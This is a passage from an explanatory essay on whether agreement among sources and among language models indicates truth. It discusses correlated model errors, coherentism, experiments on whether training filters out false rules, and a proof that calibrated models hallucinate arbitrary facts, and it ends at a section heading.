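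Even a small departure from independence can make the calculation badly wrong. Suppose something misleads all ten witnesses in the same way in one case in a hundred, and otherwise they are independent and each right 60% of the time. All ten will be right only about 0.6% of the time, so when they all agree, a shared mistake is the more likely explanation, and their answer is right only 37% of the time. Sasahara and colleagues cite earlier work on this "paradox of unanimity" and also propose using it as a test. If a panel disagrees less often than independent advisers of the same accuracy would, its members probably share some of their errors.

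Kelly's London example is convincing because *r* is close to 1. Almost nobody who writes about the capital of England gets it wrong, so one atlas nearly settles the matter and a thousand more sources add very little. The example therefore doesn't show that agreement can make a doubtful claim reliable. Suppose forty travel websites say an inn dates from 1540, and they all took the date from one guidebook. The date is then only as reliable as the guidebook, even if some of the forty are blogs and others are maps, unless they found out the date in different ways. If most sources on a question are wrong, then under the witness rule their agreement is evidence for the other answer.

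Models learn from sources that may themselves have copied a single source. Ten models trained on those forty websites may all answer 1540, but their agreement still comes from one guidebook.

### Can coherence support a belief by itself?

Witnesses often make different claims that fit together. For example, one saw John at the scene of a robbery, another knows he owns the right kind of gun, and a bank clerk remembers that he deposited a large sum the next day. Philosophers called coherentists hold that a belief is justified by how it fits with a person's other beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, most of them no longer hold the stronger view that coherence is what makes a claim true.

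In a classic argument from *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946), C. I. Lewis claimed that if several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, it is probably true, because each could have told any of a huge number of false ones. Suppose that one of ten people committed a crime, and that each witness names the culprit 30% of the time and otherwise names one of the other nine at random. If three independent witnesses name the same person, there is an 86% chance that they are right. But this depends on the wrong answers being scattered. If most mistaken witnesses name the same man because he has a criminal record, their agreement is only weak evidence that he did it.

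Lewis thought each witness must have some credibility to begin with. Laurence BonJour denied this in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), claiming that enough agreement among independent witnesses could make up for the lack of it. The witness rule supports Lewis. A witness with no credibility on a yes-or-no question has an *r* of 0.5, so each such witness who agrees multiplies the odds by 1, which leaves them unchanged. Michael Huemer in 1997 and Erik Olsson in 2002 proved versions of this result. BonJour later moved away from coherentism, and Huemer decided that his own proof had used the wrong definition of independence.

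Critics raise two older objections. Many coherent systems contradict one another, so coherence can't show which of them is true. A system of beliefs can also be perfectly coherent but have no connection to the world, like a description of Middle-earth's geography. Most coherentists reply by giving a special role to beliefs that come from experience, such as the belief that there is a cup on the table in front of you. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many of these theories then become a weak form of foundationalism, in which coherence can strengthen existing credibility but cannot create it. A model trained only on text has no observations of its own, so any initial credibility its claims have comes from the people who wrote the text, some of whom observed what they described.

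### The impossibility results

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann (2003) and Olsson (2005) proved that no measure of coherence can guarantee that a more coherent set of reports is more likely to be true, even when the witnesses are independent, all have some credibility, and other things are equal.

Philosophers have proposed many such measures. Tomoji Shogenji's measure divides the probability that two claims are both true by what that probability would be if the claims were independent. The formula for pointwise mutual information uses the same ratio, but for the appearance of words instead of the truth of claims. Another measure divides the probability that all the claims are true by the probability that at least one is.

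An invented example shows how Bovens and Hartmann's proof works. In one office, Dee, Eve and Finn work as a team. All three are in on 10% of nights, exactly two on 15%, and nobody on 75%. In another office, Ann, Bob and Cal take turns, so exactly one is in on 90% of nights, and all three are in on the other 10%. Each office has three independent witnesses, one for each person, and each witness reports that their person was in last night. Both measures rate the reports about the team as more coherent. The table gives the probability that all three reports are true.

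| Reliability of each witness | Dee, Eve and Finn | Ann, Bob and Cal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 45% | 38% |
| 0.9 | 85% | 90% |

When the witnesses are very reliable, the main risk is the false set of reports that takes the fewest mistakes. One mistake can produce a false set about the team, because two of its members are sometimes in without the third, while a false set about Ann, Bob and Cal takes two. When the witnesses are less reliable, several mistakes at once become more plausible. Reports about the team then have an advantage, because the most common alternative, an empty office, takes three mistakes, while the usual alternative for Ann, Bob and Cal takes only two.

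A measure of coherence that depends only on what the witnesses reported gives the same ranking in both rows of the table, so it is wrong in one of them. Olsson reached a similar conclusion with two witnesses who make the same claim. He varied how probable the claim was beforehand and allowed their agreement to change the estimate of their reliability. Agreement on a surprising claim is better evidence that the witnesses are reliable, but such a claim is also less likely to start with. Which effect is stronger depends on how likely the witnesses were to be reliable before they agreed.

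The proofs assume that the witnesses are independent in the sense of the witness rule, and that coherence depends only on the probabilities of the claims. Huemer questions both assumptions. Meijs and Douven, in *On the alleged impossibility of coherence*, discuss several ways for coherentists to avoid the proofs' conclusion. Some coherentists would hold more things equal when comparing two sets, but holding enough equal makes coherence favour truth by definition. The proofs also require coherence to favour the more probable set in every case. Staffan Angere accepts the proofs but found in computer simulations that, for almost all the established measures of coherence, the more coherent set was the more probable one in most cases.

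Kelly claims only that models lean towards truth, and Angere's result would be enough to support that, so the impossibility results don't refute him. A more serious problem for his argument is that the sources in a training corpus often aren't independent, though the proofs assume they are.

### How often models make the same mistake

If models made mistakes independently, two models that were both wrong would choose the same wrong answer about as often as chance predicts. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using the multiple-choice answers of 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 60% on HELM. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

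Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed more often. But more accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that errors become more alike as models improve. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions just by being right, so the team corrected for accuracy:

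similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. The team sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the models in its group that came from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both sets of questions and was only slightly higher on hard questions than on easy ones.

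Both teams calculate chance levels by assuming that a mistaken model is equally likely to choose any wrong option. But exam writers include wrong options they expect people to find tempting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares two models' agreement with how strongly each question's wrong options attract other models. This comparison matters for explaining why models err alike, but it matters less to someone deciding whether to trust a panel of models, because their agreement on a tempting wrong answer is misleading whatever caused it.

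Faulty answer keys are a more serious problem for the trend. If the key to a question is wrong, the best models may all give the right answer, and researchers will count this as a shared error. As models improve, they make fewer real mistakes, so faulty keys account for a growing share of the errors researchers count. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), a small exploratory test, found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared some of their confident errors, and listed flawed questions as one possible cause. The rise in shared errors may therefore be smaller than it looks, though faulty keys are unlikely to explain all of it.

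Newer models also tend to make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. On 400 pairs from a standard test set, each model was right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five small open models, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. A majority vote of the three models was right 93.3% of the time, whereas three equally accurate models with independent errors would have reached about 98%.

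Adjusting for item difficulty barely changed the correlation between frontier models' errors. Randomly changing the answer key also made little difference for a larger set of small models, but faulty keys should matter more for models that make few real mistakes. The correlation between frontier models' errors and small models' errors was only 0.07, so the small models' votes added more new information, even though those models were less accurate.

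Researchers often convert such correlations into an effective number of judges, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. This number estimates how many independent judges would give an equally precise average. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Adding any number of similarly correlated models could not raise this above 2.6.

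All nine models gave the same answer to 319 of the 1,000 questions. That answer was right 90.9% of the time and wrong in 29 cases. If the models' errors were independent, we would expect it to be right 99.99% of the time. The right answer here is the one that most of 100 people gave, and people disagree about many of these questions, so some of the models' shared errors may be reasonable readings that most people did not choose.

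Correlations between pairs of models can still understate how often a whole group fails. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that 67 language models all failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, while a statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. However, that 5.2% was only 17 problems, and the models may have given different wrong answers to each.

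Voting also helps less when models make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Part of that correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes almost every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

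Agreement among models is much better evidence in mathematics. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that wrong answers to competition problems were scattered, but that models shared some misconceptions in graduate-level science. On the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, the accuracy of the panel's consensus rose from 41% with two models to 73% with six. Each AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so two models that go wrong independently are unlikely to give the same answer. These conditions are close to the ones Lewis described.

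None of these studies establishes why models make similar errors. Goel and colleagues found a stronger trend among models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that post-training contributes. But when Hossain and colleagues further trained three small models on preferences, the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly. Kim and colleagues suggest that similar internal representations may partly explain the shared errors. If so, the convergence in step 2 of the argument produces shared errors as well as shared knowledge, and agreement between models becomes weaker evidence as their representations become more alike.

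### Independent routes in science

Scientists also rely on agreement, but look for it among methods that would go wrong in different ways. In the early twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin collected about a dozen estimates of Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in one mole of a substance. They came from the jittering of particles in water, the blue of the sky, radioactive decay and other phenomena, and ranged from about 6 to 7.5 × 10²³. A mistake about radioactivity would not have affected the estimate based on the sky's colour, and a wrong method could have given almost any number. This agreement convinced most of the remaining sceptics that molecules exist.

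The biologist Richard Levins applied the same idea to mathematical models in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). Every such model simplifies, so he proposed building several that simplify in different ways and trusting the results they share. In his words, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". William Wimsatt, a philosopher of science, developed this idea in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981). He calls a result robust if several independent methods lead to it, and he warns that a result only seems robust when the methods share an unnoticed assumption.

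One of Wimsatt's examples is group selection, the idea that evolution can favour a trait because it helps a group survive. Many mathematical models predicted a weak effect, but they shared simplifying assumptions that made the effect look weak. Laboratory experiments with flour beetles found large effects.

By this standard, agreement between two language models is poor evidence, because developers train them on much of the same text. Agreement between a language model and a vision model is better evidence, because photographs are a separate source from text. People choose what to photograph, but a false sentence doesn't change what a camera records. However, vision and language models agree mainly on broad groupings, whereas language models agree with one another in detail. Most claims people want to check, such as the date of a battle, also can't be seen in a photograph.

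Convergent realists argue that scientific theories succeed because they come close to the truth. Huh and colleagues compare their hypothesis to this view. They report that language models whose geometry is closer to a vision model's do better on tests of common sense and school mathematics, which they would expect if the shared geometry were more accurate. This reasoning resembles the realists' inference from success to truth.

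Larry Laudan attacked that inference in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981). His list of successful theories about things that don't exist includes the ether theory and the theory of caloric, a fluid that was supposed to be heat. Pierre-Simon Laplace used the caloric theory to correct Newton's figure for the speed of sound and got close to the measured value. C. L. Hardin and Alexander Rosenberg, whose 1982 reply Huh and colleagues cite, answered that physicists who wrote about the ether may have been referring to the electromagnetic field, which does what they thought the ether did. But if having similar effects is enough to make something what a theory was referring to, a great many failed theories were about something real.

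Even if Laudan's objection holds, a theory's success can still be evidence for the parts of the theory that produced it. Laplace's correction depended on the fact that air warms when a sound wave compresses it, which is true whether or not heat is a fluid. Similarly, a model's success on mathematics problems is evidence that its representations of numbers are good enough for those problems, but it isn't evidence about the age of the inn, because the model could solve every problem and still have the date wrong.

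## Does training on contradictory text favour the correct answer?

A careful reader can use the witness rule to weigh sources that disagree. For step 4 of the argument to hold, training must likewise give correct statements more weight than the errors in the same text, but without a reader to judge them.

In *The philosophical misconception behind the LLM cult* (2025), the theoretical neuroscientist Romain Brette denies that training on contradictory text favours the correct answer. He imagines a corpus that contains both the claim that the Earth is round and the claim that it is flat. A model trained on it would give either answer, depending on the prompt, and sound confident both times. In his view, more text and larger models can't solve this. Nor can a corpus of academic textbooks, because science is a debate in which rival theories coexist and new theories contradict old ones. Kelly's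 argument assumes, by contrast, that the facts of science form one consistent web.

Brette is right that the training loss doesn't reward a model for resolving a contradiction. Some of the inconsistency he describes even improves prediction, since a post on a flat-Earth forum will probably go on to call the Earth flat. But he assumes that a model weights contradictory claims by how often they appear in the training text. Its answers could depart from those frequencies if it gives only its most likely answer, if it learns which sources are reliable, or if it fails to learn errors that follow no rule.

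### Choosing the likeliest answer

A trained model produces probabilities, and a separate procedure uses them to pick the output. Developers control this procedure with a setting called the temperature. At temperature τ, the procedure raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, it picks each answer with the probability the model gave it. Near 0, it almost always picks the most likely answer.

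The table gives the chance of a correct answer from a frequency-matching model trained on each of three invented corpora of 100 texts.

| Temperature | 60 right, 40 with the same error | 40 right, 60 with the same error | 40 right, six different errors with 10 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% | over 99% |

Lowering the temperature amplifies the most common answer, whether or not it is true. In the 40/60 corpus, it raises the model's error rate from 60% to 98%. In the last corpus, errors also outnumber correct answers, but the correct answer is more common than any single error, so lowering the temperature favours it.

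*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports this benefit in chess. Its three models, each with about 50 million parameters, learned from games on the website Lichess by players rated up to 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500 respectively. At a temperature near 0, the first two played at a rating of around 1,500, better than anyone whose games they had learned from. A weak player may play sensibly until one bad blunder, but players blunder in different ways, so the sensible move is often the most common one.

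The team also proved that the model needs the lower temperature. If every expert contributes equally to the answers on each question, a model that reproduces the mixture can't do better on average than the best expert. The model trained on players up to 1,500 did not surpass them at any temperature, which the researchers attribute to the lower diversity of moves in its training games. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later used simulated experts, each with their own area of knowledge, and also found that diverse data helps a model outperform its sources.

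So a model can be more reliable than every author in a contradictory corpus, which Brette's argument doesn't account for. This doesn't help with his example, though, because the error there has only one form. The model's probabilities also stay the same and only the choice of answer changes, so this isn't filtering in the sense of step 4.

### Learning which sources are reliable

If a model could learn that encyclopaedias are usually right and a certain forum is usually wrong, it might favour the encyclopaedia's answer even when the forum's answer was more common. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* gave early evidence that something like this can happen. In it, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter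 model on questions and answers about the aliases, and on statements identifying the person each alias stood for.

Each of these statements began with one of two random strings, which acted as the names of two sources. Statements from one source always agreed with the questions and answers, and statements from the other never did. A second round of training included new statements from both sources, but no questions about the new aliases. Afterwards, the model answered such questions better when the statement had come from the reliable source. The difference was small but grew with model size, first becoming noticeable at about a billion parameters.

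Some details fit this picture less well. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with statements from a source it had never seen than with statements from the reliable one, which they could not explain. In another version, where the reliable source was only usually right, the model absorbed that source's false statements more than the other source's true ones. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) suggests that the model infers a source's reliability from evidence across its training data. A model that does this will also absorb a usually reliable source's errors.

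Models can pick up subtler cues than a name. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and wrote two conflicting biographies of each. They trained Llama 2 7B on both versions equally often. When one version read like a newspaper and the other like a novel, the model gave the newspaper-style version the higher probability for 64% of the facts. It also favoured well-spelled text over misspelled text for 60% of the facts.

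Li and colleagues then tested where such preferences come from. They attributed some biographies to one group of made-up newspapers and conflicting ones to another. For some of the people, they added further biographies that mostly agreed with the first group. The model came to favour the first group's claims about the other people too. Similarly, when the team made the novels agree with nine in ten of the supporting texts, the model's preference for newspaper style reversed. They conclude that models favour features that tend to appear in texts that agree with the majority. These experiments used further training on synthetic data, so they only suggest how the original preference arose.

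In both studies, a source counts as reliable if it agrees with the rest of the training data. Training can therefore correct a common error on one question if the sources making it disagree with the rest of the data on other questions, but it can't correct a corpus that is wrong throughout. For example, a model trained mostly on church text would learn to discount astronomers who contradicted it.

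Repetition can also outweigh a preference for credible sources. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models conflicting information in the prompt. The models favoured governments and newspapers over individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this preference. They tested repetition only in the prompt, so repetition during training might have a different effect.

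### Errors that are expensive to store

Even if every source looks equally credible, errors might have less influence on a model because they are harder to learn. With logarithms to base 2, the training loss, −log *p*, is the number of bits needed to record the next token for someone who already has the model's predictions. A model that predicts text well can therefore compress it well. *Learning Is Forgetting; LLM Training as Lossy Compression* argues that language models retain only the information in their training data that is relevant to their objective.

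Suppose a corpus contains 5,000 algebra problems, each with a wrong solution. If every author made the same mistake, the errors are coherent, and one short rule predicts all 5,000 wrong answers. If each author instead picked at random from 16 plausible wrong answers, the errors are random, and recording them takes 4 bits per problem, or 20,000 bits in total. A model with limited capacity might learn the correct method, which covers every problem, and never learn the random errors properly. Limited capacity need not stop it from learning a coherent error, because a false rule can be as short as the true one.

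This argument is incomplete. If half the solutions in a corpus are wrong, a perfect predictor gives half its probability to wrong answers, however much capacity they take to store. When it can't predict which wrong answer comes next, it divides that half among the possible ones. Compression would therefore favour the correct answer only in a model that has learned the errors less well than it could, and experiments are needed to find out whether this happens.

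### Why pairwise comparisons mislead

To test whether a model favours the correct answer, researchers usually compare the probability it gives a problem's correct solution with the probability it gives one wrong solution, and count how often the correct one is more probable. Krestnikov (2026) explains in the single-author preprint *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* why this pairwise test can indicate a preference that isn't there.

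The expression 3(2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15. If half the solutions in a corpus give this answer and the other half are split equally among ten errors, a model that matches these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.05. The correct answer is more probable than each error, so the model scores 100% on pairwise comparisons, although it gives half its probability to wrong answers. If there were only one error, it would also get 0.5, and the comparison would be a tie. In general, each of *N* equally common errors gets 0.5/*N*, so the correct answer is more probable than any single error when *N* is 2 or more.

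An experiment that compares random errors with coherent ones is therefore biased. Random errors take more forms, so they lose more comparisons even if training filters out nothing.

Krestnikov's solution is to add up all the possible errors:

share = *P*(correct) / (*P*(correct) + Σ *P*(falseᵢ))

The sum runs over every wrong solution that his error-generating program could have written for that problem. In the example, the share is 0.5/(0.5 + 10 × 0.05) = 0.5. When correct and wrong solutions are equally frequent, a frequency-matching model scores 0.5 for any number of forms, so 0.5 is the measure's null, the score for a model with no preference. A share above 0.5 means the correct answer has more weight than its frequency would give it.

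### Equal numbers of right and wrong solutions

Krestnikov trained models from scratch on 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus the errors were random, so the problem above might end in 2x + 11. In another, the errors followed one false rule for each type of problem. For example, a rule that multiplies only the first term in a bracket turns 3(2x + 5) into 6x + 5, so the final answer is 2x + 5.

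The table gives the results in per cent, averaged over four training runs for each size. The null for both shares is 50.

| Parameters | Pairwise wins, random errors | Share, random errors | Share, coherent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7 | 18.6 | 43.5 |
| 12 million | 84.1 | 31.6 | 45.8 |
| 26 million | 89.2 | 44.1 | 46.4 |
| 86 million | 87.4 | 59.0 | 48.8 |

The models appear to filter out random errors strongly at every size on the pairwise test, but the share shows filtering only at 86 million parameters. Even at that size, the share is only 9 points above chance, compared with 37 for the pairwise score.

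The smaller models have low shares because they haven't learned the mathematics well enough, not because they favour errors. They put some of their probability on wrong answers that never appeared in training. When Krestnikov trained models of the same sizes on a related corpus with no errors, the smallest had a share of only 64%, compared with 99.7% for the largest. In a separate corpus, where each problem appeared with either a right or a wrong solution, the share for random errors was above the null in models with 12 million or more parameters and reached 59.4% at 86 million.

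Training did not favour correct solutions over coherent errors at any size. The correct solution got the higher probability in slightly under 50% of problems, mainly because the wrong solutions were a little shorter, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. Among problems whose solutions were equally long, the shares were 46.7% to 49.3%.

The models then favoured whichever rule was more common. The smallest models favoured the wrong solution in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did. The pairwise test is fair here because each problem had only one possible error. With random errors, the correct answer kept an advantage even when outnumbered. At 86 million parameters, with four random errors for every correct solution, its share was 36%, compared with the 20% that frequency matching would give.

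The share can also overstate the model's preference for the correct answer, because it leaves out wrong answers that aren't on Krestnikov's list. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5, the listed errors 0.35, and other wrong answers 0.15. The share is 0.5/0.85, or 59%, although the model is as likely to be wrong as right. Krestnikov acknowledges that his error-free models can't rule out every bias in models trained on contradictions. Unlisted errors are a less plausible explanation for the result on the corpus with four errors per problem, because the model would have to put more than a third of its probability on them.

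Random errors also harmed the models' answers less than coherent errors did. At 86 million parameters, models trained on random errors solved 53% of new problems when they wrote out their most likely solution, compared with 36% for models trained on coherent errors. At 12 million, the figures were 47% and 32%, although the share at that size did not indicate a preference for the correct answer. Taking the most likely answer helps when the errors are scattered, as it did in chess.

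### Two experiments that became controls

In an earlier version of his paper, Krestnikov presented two experiments as evidence that compression does the filtering. In the revised version, he withdraws that interpretation and keeps both experiments as negative controls, which show how large an effect can appear in the measurements when there is none.

One experiment increased the number of false rules, with each problem's error coming from a rule chosen at random. Each rule is short, but a model also has to store which rule goes with which problem. If having to store this extra information led the model to filter out the errors, the correct answer's share of the probability should rise as soon as there are two rules. The share was 47.9% with one rule, 47.8% with two and 38.7% with ten. The pairwise score rose from 47% with one rule to 79% with two and 90% with ten, but only because the false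 answers' probability was split among more strings.

The other experiment used a single false rule and made it longer. The rule added an error to the product of two numbers, taking the error from a table of *L* entries. With the four entries 3, −2, 5 and 7, for instance, the remainder after dividing the first number by four picks the entry. For 6 × 7 the remainder is 2, which picks the third entry, so the rule gives 42 + 5 = 47. A longer table takes more bits to store, so under the compression account the model should favour the correct answer more strongly as *L* grows.

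Using models with 86 million parameters, Krestnikov compared the probability of the correct answer with that of the one error the rule produced. The correct answer's share of their combined probability rose from 56% to 72% as the table of errors grew from one entry to 64. When he included every error in the table, the correct answer's share fell from 56% to 51%. A model that hasn't learned a long table spreads its probability over many possible errors, so the one the rule selects gets little of it.

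These results remove the evidence that longer false rules lose more weight, though compression may still play a part. Krestnikov now treats compression as the motivation for his experiments, not as a mechanism he has measured.

### When a model can predict the error

Krestnikov next kept the list of possible errors fixed and changed only the rule for choosing among them. For example, the last digit of a number in the problem might determine which of ten errors appears. A model can learn this rule and then predict the wrong answer. A rule that uses the last digits of two or three numbers is harder to learn. The table gives the shares for models with 474 million parameters on new problems.

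| What selects the error | Share of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Chance | 54.9% |
| All the numbers in the problem (not learned by the model) | 54.8% |
| The last digits of three numbers | 48.8% |
| The last digits of two numbers | 49.2% |
| The last digit of one number | 43.4% |

The correct answer therefore had an advantage only when the model couldn't predict the error. With one consistent false rule, the share was 49.9%. The same contrast appeared in models with up to 3.08 billion parameters, where the share was 56.6% for random errors, 49.3% for a consistent false rule and 43.7% for errors selected by one digit.

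Although the correct answer's share was 43%, the models still preferred it to the selected error, giving it 65% of the probability when only those two are compared. The rest of the shortfall came from the other errors on the list, so the models may have been less certain of the mathematics. The corpora also contained different problems, which may have differed in difficulty. The experiment is stronger evidence that predictable errors escape filtering than that training makes a model favour them.

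The advantage over random errors did not grow with size either. It was 6.8 points above the null for a model with 418 million parameters and 6.6 points for one with 3.08 billion. Both used a newer design than the smaller models. A model of the older design with 413 million parameters reached only 51.2%, so part of the effect may depend on design.

### One false rule that lost weight

One coherent error doesn't fit the pattern. When the table of offsets had a single entry, so that the false rule always added the same amount to the product, the correct answer's share was 62.6% in the smallest models and 55.6% at 86 million parameters. The solutions matched in length and the error had only one form, so neither factor explains this result.

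Krestnikov has no explanation backed by measurements. He points out that this rule changed only the first multiplication in a solution and left the rest correct. If the solutions contained further multiplications, the corpus would have included more correct multiplications than false ones. The model may then have favoured the correct rule because it appeared more often. Alternatively, the model may have given the false rule less weight because it conflicted with the rest of the text, which is close to Kelly's idea.

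Two smaller experiments bear on that possibility. In one, Krestnikov added checks to the problems, so that a false rule in one kind of problem led to conflicts in another. The correct solution's pairwise score rose from 47% to 71% in the smallest models, and from 51% to 61% in models with 86 million parameters. In the other, he mixed correct problems of different kinds into a corpus with coherent errors. The pairwise score on differentiation rose from 35% to 56% when these added problems made up a quarter of the corpus, but fell again when they made up half. Both results are weak evidence because Krestnikov did not use the share to measure them. Still, these experiments are the most direct tests here of whether models give errors less weight when the errors conflict with correct text on other subjects.

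### Swapping names in Wikipedia

Algebra is unlike most text that language models learn from, so Krestnikov also used 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia. In one corpus, he replaced each name with a random name of the same type. In another, he replaced each name consistently, so that France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. Each corpus contained equal amounts of altered and unaltered text.

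With consistent replacements, the true version of a new paragraph won 46% to 49% of comparisons, so the models showed no preference for it. The pairwise test is fair here because each paragraph has only one altered version. But consistent replacement can leave a sentence true, as when "Paris is the capital of France" becomes "Tokyo is the capital of Japan". This makes it a less clean test of falsehood than a wrong rule in algebra.

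With random replacements, the model favoured the true version in about 70% of comparisons, but this doesn't show that it filtered out the errors. A typical paragraph had eight names to replace, which allowed so many false versions that a model merely matching frequencies would favour the true one in nearly every comparison. The correct version's share of the total probability, a measure that works for algebra, can't show filtering of random errors in ordinary text either. Even paragraphs with only one name had about 2,800 possible replacements on average, and a model trained only on true paragraphs gave the correct version less than 6% of the total probability, because the small probabilities on the others added up.

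### From small models to frontier models

Krestnikov's largest model has 3.08 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model, and he makes no claims about production systems. His results can still refute the general claim that next-token training always gives correct statements more weight than the errors that contradict them. It didn't do so for the false rules in his main corpora, and making the models larger within the range he tested made no difference.

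The results can't show that a frontier model would treat a false rule the same way. Krestnikov gave right and wrong solutions the same style and frequency, but in ordinary text correct algebra is far more common than any single mistake and often comes from more reliable sources. A frontier model has also been trained on physics, accountancy and computer code that depend on multiplying out brackets correctly, so a false rule would conflict with them. Kelly's argument relies on such conflicts, and most of the synthetic corpora contained few of them. These models also had no post-training, in which developers may reward correct answers to mathematics problems. Common misconceptions, and false facts that researchers implant in large models, are a more direct test of which falsehoods survive in practice.

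Greater size might weaken the filtering of some errors. Whether an error seems random depends on what the model can learn, and larger models can learn more complicated patterns. Suppose a group of websites gets medicine doses wrong according to an obscure rule involving the patient's age and weight. A small model may fail to learn the rule and may therefore give these errors less weight, while a larger one may learn it and reproduce them accurately. Krestnikov's experiments don't show whether this happens. Even his 3.08-billion-parameter model failed to learn the rule that used all the numbers in a problem, and he tested the rules based on two or three digits only in models with up to 474 million parameters.

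## Which falsehoods survive training?

Krestnikov's false rules had little other text to conflict with, but falsehoods in ordinary training data vary greatly in how much they conflict with other text. A wrong birthday for a stranger conflicts with almost nothing else a model reads. A popular myth conflicts with the research but agrees with every text that repeats it. A false law of gravity conflicts with centuries of astronomy and engineering. If errors lose weight because they fit badly with the rest of the data, as step 4 of the argument requires, the wrong birthday should survive training most easily and the false law of gravity least easily.

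### Facts that nothing else bears on

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since he was born in the autumn.

Coherence can't help a model work out someone's birthday, because what he studied and where he works fit every date equally well. Kalai and colleagues call such facts arbitrary. They prove that a model trained only to predict text will get some of them wrong even if every sentence in its training data is true.

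The proof compares generating answers with the easier task of judging them. The judging test uses a set of birthday claims, half of them true and half picked at random from the false ones. The model counts as accepting a claim if it gives that date a probability above 1/364, because each person has 364 wrong dates. The model's error rate when generating answers is at least about twice its error rate when judging them. For a birthday it has never seen, a model can do no better than give each date a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold, so it rejects every claim and is wrong about the true half. When it generates a date, it is wrong 364 times in 365.

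This result applies to calibrated models. A model is calibrated here if the answers to which it gives a probability above the threshold make up the same share of its own output as of real text. Ordinary training pushes a model towards calibration, because scaling the probabilities of those answers up or down would lower a miscalibrated model's loss.

To estimate how often a model will meet a fact it has not seen, the proof uses an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list. Each of those 20 would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 99, so the chance that the next bird is a new species is about 20%. In the same way, the share of training examples whose fact appears only once estimates the share of future questions about facts that never appeared. With a probability of at least 99%,

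error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where *N* is the number of training examples, *s* is the share that state a fact found nowhere else in the data, *E* is the number of possible wrong answers, and δ measures how far the model is from calibration.

Suppose the training data contain 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. Then *s* is 0.2, the next two terms come to 0.005 and 0.015, and a calibrated model gets at least 18% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can achieve an error rate of about 20%, so the bound is nearly exact. The model may have memorised all 20 million birthdays that are mentioned once, but the bound depends on their number because it indicates how many other birthdays are missing from the training data.

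Kalai and Vempala had proved an earlier version, without prompts or the option of answering "I don't know", in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). That version assumed that every unseen statement was equally likely to be a fact. *Innovation* (2026) describes a relaxed form, in which this likelihood can differ from the average by up to a fixed factor. The relaxed form matters for Kelly's argument because it covers facts that other knowledge helps to predict. For example, someone called Noel is a little more likely than most people to have been born at Christmas. The bound weakens as a model's other knowledge favours the right answer more strongly, but such knowledge helps very little with most birthdays.

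### Why the guesses survive post-training

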